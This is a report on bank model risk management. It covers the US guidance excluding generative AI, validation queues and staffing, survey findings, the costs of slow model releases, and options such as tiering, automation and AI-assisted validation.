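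A third of the banks keep no logs for generative models, and few systematically review their prompt logs. Few formally evaluate their human review. Some of the largest international banks and some newer challengers use tools to test whether that review works, while others rely on judgement. The lack of evaluation is probably the most serious finding, because human review is the control that makes a drafting tool seem safe, and a bank that has never tested its reviewers doesn't know what share of errors they catch.

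*Banks are automating GenAI testing, but scope varies widely*, which draws on the same study, reports that almost a third of the banks have partly automated the testing of generative models. Few let an automatic judge approve a model by itself, which seems wise. Model risk teams told Risk.net that they were getting more AI work without more resources, so the pressure to automate will probably grow.

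### Room to experiment, or a gap

Supporters of the exclusion argue that detailed rules would soon have been out of date. The American Banker article calls the flexibility an honest acknowledgement that these tools keep changing, and adds that not using models is also a risk. A bank that holds back AI tools for finding security flaws until they pass a validation designed for credit models may be easier to attack. *SR 11-7 Just Wrote Itself Out of the GenAI Conversation* (2026), from the open-source software industry foundation FINOS, argued that the exclusion gave banks a chance to help shape the rules through the request for information. That argument has weakened because months have passed and regulators have not issued the request.

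American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out many concerns themselves, especially about agents. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies. Supervisors have also grown more worried. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported in October that banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain the risks.

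The exclusion changed less than either side implies, because SR 26-2 is not enforceable even for the models it covers, and supervisors can still act on unsafe practices and violations of law. A former president of the Philadelphia Federal Reserve argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) that examiners have usable tools even without new rules. The Wells Fargo framework shows that a competent bank can adapt the old methods to a drafting tool whose output people check.

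The case that US guidance has a gap is stronger for agents. No US guidance specifies how much evidence a bank should have before it lets software move money, and the OCC's framework is only for that agency's examiners. The footnote in SR 26-2 leaves the gap to each bank's own risk management, and the banks that keep no logs would struggle to show that their risk management covers it.

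## What the process does to the speed of iteration

The lending bank's data scientists tried 200 variants of the boosted trees without asking anyone's permission. The model risk process slows releases, not this kind of iteration, so it limits how often the bank can deploy a better model and learn from the results.

### The release calendar

Suppose one version of the trees takes this long:

| Stage | Weeks |
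|---|---|
| Development | 10 |
| Documentation | 4 |
| Validation | 10 |
| Fixes | 4 |
| Implementation | 6 |
| Total | 34 |

If the bank starts each version after releasing the one before, it can release about 1.5 versions a year (52 weeks / 34 weeks). Halving the validation time cuts the total to 29 weeks and raises the rate to about 1.8. Without validation and the fixes, each version would still take 20 weeks, and the bank could release only 2.6 a year.

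The bank could also overlap the versions. Development, documentation and fixes take the data scientists 18 weeks per version, so they could in principle finish 2.9 versions a year if other staff handled the rest. But they would design each new version before seeing the previous one in use.

A slow validation schedule also encourages the team to bundle changes, because five small changes in one release need one validation instead of five. If the bank then starts approving too many bad loans, it will struggle to tell which of the five changes caused the problem.

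On the earlier figures, the trees are worth $3.12 million a year more than the old scorecard, so each week of delay costs about $60,000 and the 10 weeks of validation cost $600,000. The validators found that newly self-employed borrowers defaulted far more often than the model predicted, with 60 unexpected defaults a quarter at $6,000 each, or $360,000 a quarter. If sending these applicants to a loan officer prevents half of that loss, the savings will cover the cost of the delay in about 10 months.

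Releasing credit models faster would help the bank less than one might expect from the time saved, because it still has to wait a year to see which borrowers default. A fraud team has more to gain, since a new fraud model may be out of date after 34 weeks.

### How queues lengthen validation

Validators may spend only two of the 10 weeks working on the trees. For the rest of the time, the model waits behind others. The simplest model of a queue has one team that reviews one model at a time, with submissions at random intervals and widely varying review times. The average wait is then:

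W = S·ρ / (1 − ρ)

S is the average review time and ρ is the share of the time that the team is busy. With a review time of two weeks, and 24 weeks for everything else in the calendar, the results are:

| Team is busy | Average wait, in review times | Wait plus review | Whole calendar | Releases a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 4 weeks | 28 weeks | 1.9 |
| 80% | 4 | 10 weeks | 34 weeks | 1.5 |
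| 90% | 9 | 20 weeks | 44 weeks | 1.2 |
| 95% | 19 | 40 weeks | 64 weeks | 0.8 |

A validation team that goes from being busy 80% of the time to 90% takes on an eighth more work, but the average wait more than doubles. Increases of about that size are common. McKinsey's *Evolving model risk management in the age of AI* reports that annual validation volumes rose by more than 10% in its latest survey of banks in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and that about 80% of the banks expected more models to need validation in the coming year. If a team that was busy 80% of the time got 10% more work and no more staff, it would be busy 88% of the time, and the average wait would rise from 4 review times to 7.3.

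The formula overstates the wait for large teams. If five validators work separately and any of them can take the next model, the average wait is about 0.6 review times when they are busy 80% of the time and 1.5 at 90%. With more than 100 such validators, the queue almost disappears.

But a model that only one validator understands has to wait for that person. In Deloitte's *EMEA Model Risk Management Survey* (2025), which covered 87 banks in Europe, the Middle East and South Africa, 75% had less than 5% of their validation staff working on AI models. About two-thirds of the medium-sized banks, with €30 billion to €100 billion in assets, had no more than ten validators. The lending bank is roughly that size, so its boosted trees could easily end up waiting for one specialist, even if the validators of ordinary regressions have time to spare.

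### What surveys say about workload and staff

RMA's 2024 survey is a useful baseline, although it predates the new US guidance and much of the recent growth in AI. Banks with more than $250 billion in assets had a mean of 115 people validating models and said they were 18 short of the ideal. If the ideal staff of 133 would be busy 80% of the time, the actual staff would be busy about 93%. That would triple the wait for work only one person can do but barely change it if all 115 people were interchangeable, so the effect depends on which skills the missing 18 would have brought.

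A shortfall reported by managers is also weak evidence, since few department heads think they have too many staff, but other surveys are consistent with it. In 2026, respondents to ProSight's survey said that banks of all sizes lacked the staff they needed. PwC's *Model Risk Management in 2024* (2025) surveyed 65 institutions, mostly banks and insurers. It found that 43% used outside help with model risk work, and 71% of those gave lack of capacity as a reason. The complaint in Risk.net's *Model Risk Benchmarking* about having more AI work but no more resources is also consistent with a shortfall.

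Much of the work is rechecking old models. In RMA's survey, half the banks validated their riskiest models every two years, a quarter every year, and the rest less often. A bank with RMA's average of 175 models, split evenly between three tiers that are validated every two, three and five years, would have to complete about 60 validations a year before it looked at anything new. Some banks do much more. Those in Deloitte's survey validated 39% of their models every year, 35% every two or three years, and the rest every five years, only once or never.

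### How long validation takes

The best published figures on validation times are several years old. McKinsey's *Model risk management 2.0 evolves to address continued uncertainty of risk-related events*, which seems to date from 2021 or 2022, gives these averages:

| | US, first validation | Europe, first validation | US, later validations | Europe, later validations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 12 weeks | 20 weeks | 7 weeks | 11 weeks |
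| Tier 2 | 6 weeks | 13 weeks | 5 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Tier 3 | 4 weeks | 9 weeks | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |

The 10 weeks in the example fall between the American and European averages for Tier 2. The averages come from banks' own answers, and McKinsey doesn't say whether they include time in the queue. They also cover all kinds of models, and boosted trees probably take longer than most.

Validation seems to be a fairly small part of the total. McKinsey's *Scaling analytics across financial services* draws on a 2022 survey of model risk executives at 27 North American banks, where getting a model from idea to use could take 15 to 18 months. That is about twice the example's 34 weeks. Even a Tier 1 validation of 12 weeks would take up less than a fifth of it. McKinsey found problems at every stage, including slow access to data, late involvement of lawyers and compliance staff, and different computing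 environments for development and release. (It sells advice on fixing such problems, and it suggests that banks could halve the time.)

### How much of the delay comes from the guidance

US trade groups blamed the 2011 guidance for much of the delay. PYMNTS's *AI Regulatory Reform Gets Closer Ties to Banking Innovation* (2025) reports that the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, told the White House in October 2025 that applying the guidance to generative or adaptive AI had delayed approvals by up to nine months. That figure is the maximum, and typical delays could be much shorter. In a letter to the same office, the Consumer Bankers Association (2025) argued that documentation and validation caused "unwarranted delays" even for low-risk AI and made it hard for banks to keep pace with less closely supervised competitors. The association gave no measurements to support its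 argument about model risk.

The fairest test would compare banks with lenders outside the guidance, but nobody appears to have published one. It would need release dates for similar models at both kinds of lender. It would also need their later losses, because a lender can save time by skipping useful checks.

The example gives a rough idea of what such a comparison might find. A careful lender outside the guidance would still need 10 weeks to develop the trees and six to implement them. It would also want a colleague to spend two weeks looking for faults, and would need four weeks to fix them. It might spend two weeks on documentation instead of four. That adds up to 24 weeks, or about 2.2 releases a year. The lender would save 10 weeks, two from shorter documentation and eight from having no queue.

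It is debatable whether the guidance is to blame for those eight weeks. US guidance has never specified how many validators a bank must hire, so a bank with a long queue could shorten it by hiring more. But the guidance is one reason so many other models are in the queue.

American banks validated new models faster than European banks did, even though they were subject to SR 11-7, the most prominent guidance on model risk in the world. This is also evidence against blaming the text of SR 11-7 for slow validation. The comparison is rough, because more of the European models may have been for calculating capital, a use that requires a supervisor's permission.

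Banks also add work by reading guidance strictly, as the OCC's 2025 clarification on yearly validation suggests. In Consultancy.eu's *The evolving economics of model risk management in financial services* (2026), Richard Whiting, a partner at the consultancy 4most, argues that a bank's own policies largely determine its workload, because the bank decides what counts as a model and how often to validate it. He also says that incomplete documentation from developers leads to repeated rounds of review. 4most sells validation services, but Whiting places much of the blame on its potential customers.

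Banks had some reason to be strict. According to American Banker, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was in effect a rule, though regulators had issued it as guidance. A bank that expects an examiner to treat every "should" as a "must" will document more than the text requires.

Examiners seem to have made this worse by being inconsistent. The Consumer Bankers Association called the 2011 guidance an effective foundation but complained that agencies interpreted it differently. Risk.net's *BPI says SR 11-7 should go; bank model risk chiefs say ‘no’* reports that banks' model risk executives opposed the Bank Policy Institute's call for repeal and wanted consistent supervision and audit instead. These executives have an interest in keeping the guidance because it gives their departments authority, but their complaint about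 consistency is more credible because a lobby group for the banks' retail business made it too.

### What British firms told the Bank of England

The Bank of England held three roundtables in late 2025 to find out what was holding back AI in the firms it supervises, and published a summary in February 2026. One was for challenger banks and larger banks focused on the UK, one for the biggest international banks, and one for insurers.

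Several participants called SS1/23 pragmatic, and most saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI. They also said their own risk departments were cautious about AI, which could delay its release. They disagreed about whether this much caution was right or avoidable. Possible reasons for the caution included a shortage of AI skills and a wish to prove comprehensively that the firm was meeting supervisors' expectations.

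These two views are compatible. Even if guidance is flexible, a risk department can do more than the guidance requires because that feels safer. However, the firms were talking to their own supervisor, with officials from the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority present, so they had a reason to be polite about SS1/23. The summary also doesn't give the number of firms that held each view.

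At a consultancy's roundtable in October 2025, British model risk managers from 10 banks and building societies welcomed the clarity of SS1/23 and the higher standing it gave their work. But they said it had required many more staff and raised costs materially (Oliver Wyman, 2025).

Firms at the Bank of England's roundtables also described delays that had little to do with model risk. UK law sometimes requires a written assessment of a project's risks to people's privacy, and several participants said this slowed their releases. Contract negotiations took longer because some AI suppliers didn't know what regulated firms needed from them. International firms had to satisfy different rules in different countries.

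Wider surveys show a similar pattern. In 2024, UK financial firms reported that the main regulatory constraints on their use of AI concerned data protection, resilience and cybersecurity (techUK, *New findings from BoE and FCA survey on AI adoption*). Whittaker (2026), in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, expected results from the next round of that survey by the end of 2026. CCAF's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, which covers 628 financial institutions, AI vendors and authorities, lists data quality, old computer systems and access to talent as the persistent constraints.

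Vendors can also delay validation. In ProSight's 2026 survey, only 2% of respondents said vendors described the hidden parts of their models very well or better. When documentation was deficient, 84% asked the vendor for more, and each request adds a further delay.

ProSight's figures on AI are the strongest evidence that validation isn't the main obstacle everywhere. Of its respondents, 42% said their institutions never validated the AI systems in their separate AI inventories, and 38% said they did so only sometimes. Yet only 29% of institutions were running and monitoring any AI system in regular use. Validation can't have delayed tools that an institution never validated, although other reviews might have.

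The bank probably reviews a conventional model like the boosted trees because of the guidance, but the review takes as long as it does mostly because of staffing and the bank's own habits. For bought AI tools, contracts and data protection may matter more. Nobody has the data to put percentages on these causes.

SR 26-2 relaxed the guidance on reviews and independence, which should provide better evidence of whether the old text was the main cause of delay. If it was, US validation times should fall over the next year or two at banks that keep the same staff, and ProSight's next survey could show whether they have. Risk.net's *Model risk managers see growing regulatory divergence* reports that most banks expect lighter scrutiny of model risk in the United States and tighter scrutiny in Europe. That divergence would also allow a comparison between the two regions.

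### Reviewing by tier

Banks can shorten the queue fastest by reviewing their less important models less often. The bank with about 60 repeat validations a year, 12 of them for the lowest tier, might also have 20 new or changed models to validate. Suppose each lowest-tier validation takes half as long as the others, and the team is busy 90% of the time. If the bank validates lowest-tier models only when something changes, and nothing does that year, the team is busy about 83% of the time. This removes only 8% of the work, but the average wait falls from nine times the length of an average review to about five times.

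Tiers can also determine how thorough a review is. An older McKinsey article, *A strategic vision for model risk management*, found that most European banks used tiers to decide how often to validate a model but not how deeply.

Skipping reviews of low-tier models to save time risks missing problems. In RMA's 2024 survey, almost 90% of banks had found problems through their regular reviews, though most said this happened less than half the time, and 68% said a review had sometimes led to an immediate full validation. Faster treatment for low tiers also gives owners another reason to argue for a low tier, or to claim that a tool isn't a model at all. The British managers at Oliver Wyman's roundtable discussed that incentive openly. A bank could guard against both problems by fully validating a few randomly chosen low-tier models each year.

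### Involving validators from the start

A validator who sees the list of 150 variables in week three can point out that one of them includes calls from the collections department, and removing it then takes a day. If the validator first sees the list in week 15, the data scientists have to rebuild the model and test it on new sealed loans. If early involvement cut validation from 10 weeks to seven and fixes from four weeks to two, the schedule would shrink to 29 weeks, the same as halving the validation time.

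The validators can avoid judging their own advice later by asking questions and recording objections without proposing solutions, and by having someone else write the final report. They should also not look at the sealed sample until the end. This takes more people, which is awkward for a bank with ten validators.

### Automating tests and documents

Software can rerun the developers' code, compare 10,000 scores from the production system, repeat the calibration test and fill in the standard parts of a report. McKinsey estimates that automation can reduce validation time by 30% to 50%.

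The benefit could be even larger when models queue for review. Suppose automation cuts the average review from two weeks to 1.2 for every model. The team is then busy 48% of the time instead of 80%, and the average wait falls from eight weeks to 1.1. Validation takes 2.3 weeks in total instead of 10, and the bank can make about two releases a year. But if the bank then cuts the team until it is busy 80% of the time and reviews take two weeks again, the gain in speed disappears.

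Actual results have been more modest. Deloitte found that 44% of banks had automated some statistical tests, but only 14% had automated report writing. Automation had significantly improved efficiency at 26% of banks and made no difference at 36%. One possible reason is that statistical tests take little of a validator's time compared with reading documents and waiting for answers.

Automated tests also check only for faults that somebody has already thought of. They would catch a missing income coded as zero if the bank had added that test after an earlier mistake, but they wouldn't show whether 12 months is the right period for counting defaults. Similarly, automatically generated documents can list the model's settings accurately but leave out why the data scientists chose them.

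Some work could be done once for the whole industry. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026) recommends a voluntary scheme in which independent assessors check AI suppliers against common standards, so that each bank doesn't have to send its own questionnaire. Each bank would still have to manage the risks of its own use of the AI. If the assessor missed a fault, though, every bank that relied on the assessment could miss it too.

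### Using AI to validate models

AI can take over more of the reading. McKinsey describes systems of agents that carry out a validation from data extraction to the final report, and Whiting says banks are starting to use AI to process and review documents. A language model could compare the code for the boosted trees with their documentation in minutes and list the differences.

The share of faults that get through depends on whether the AI is a second reviewer or the only one. Suppose a human validator and an AI each miss 20% of serious faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% of faults get past both. If the AI instead misses half of the faults that the human misses, 10% get through. If the AI replaces the human, 20% get through, the same as with the human alone, though the review is faster. The overlap between the human's and the AI's misses could be especially large if the data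 scientists used the same language model to write the code, because it may fail to notice its own mistakes.

The lending bank can measure this before it relies on the tool. It could take 50 old submissions, plant coding faults like those found in its own validation, along with some design errors, and count how many of each the AI and the human validators find. If the AI catches nearly all the coding faults but few of the design errors, the bank could let it do most of the code checking and give the validators more time to review the design.
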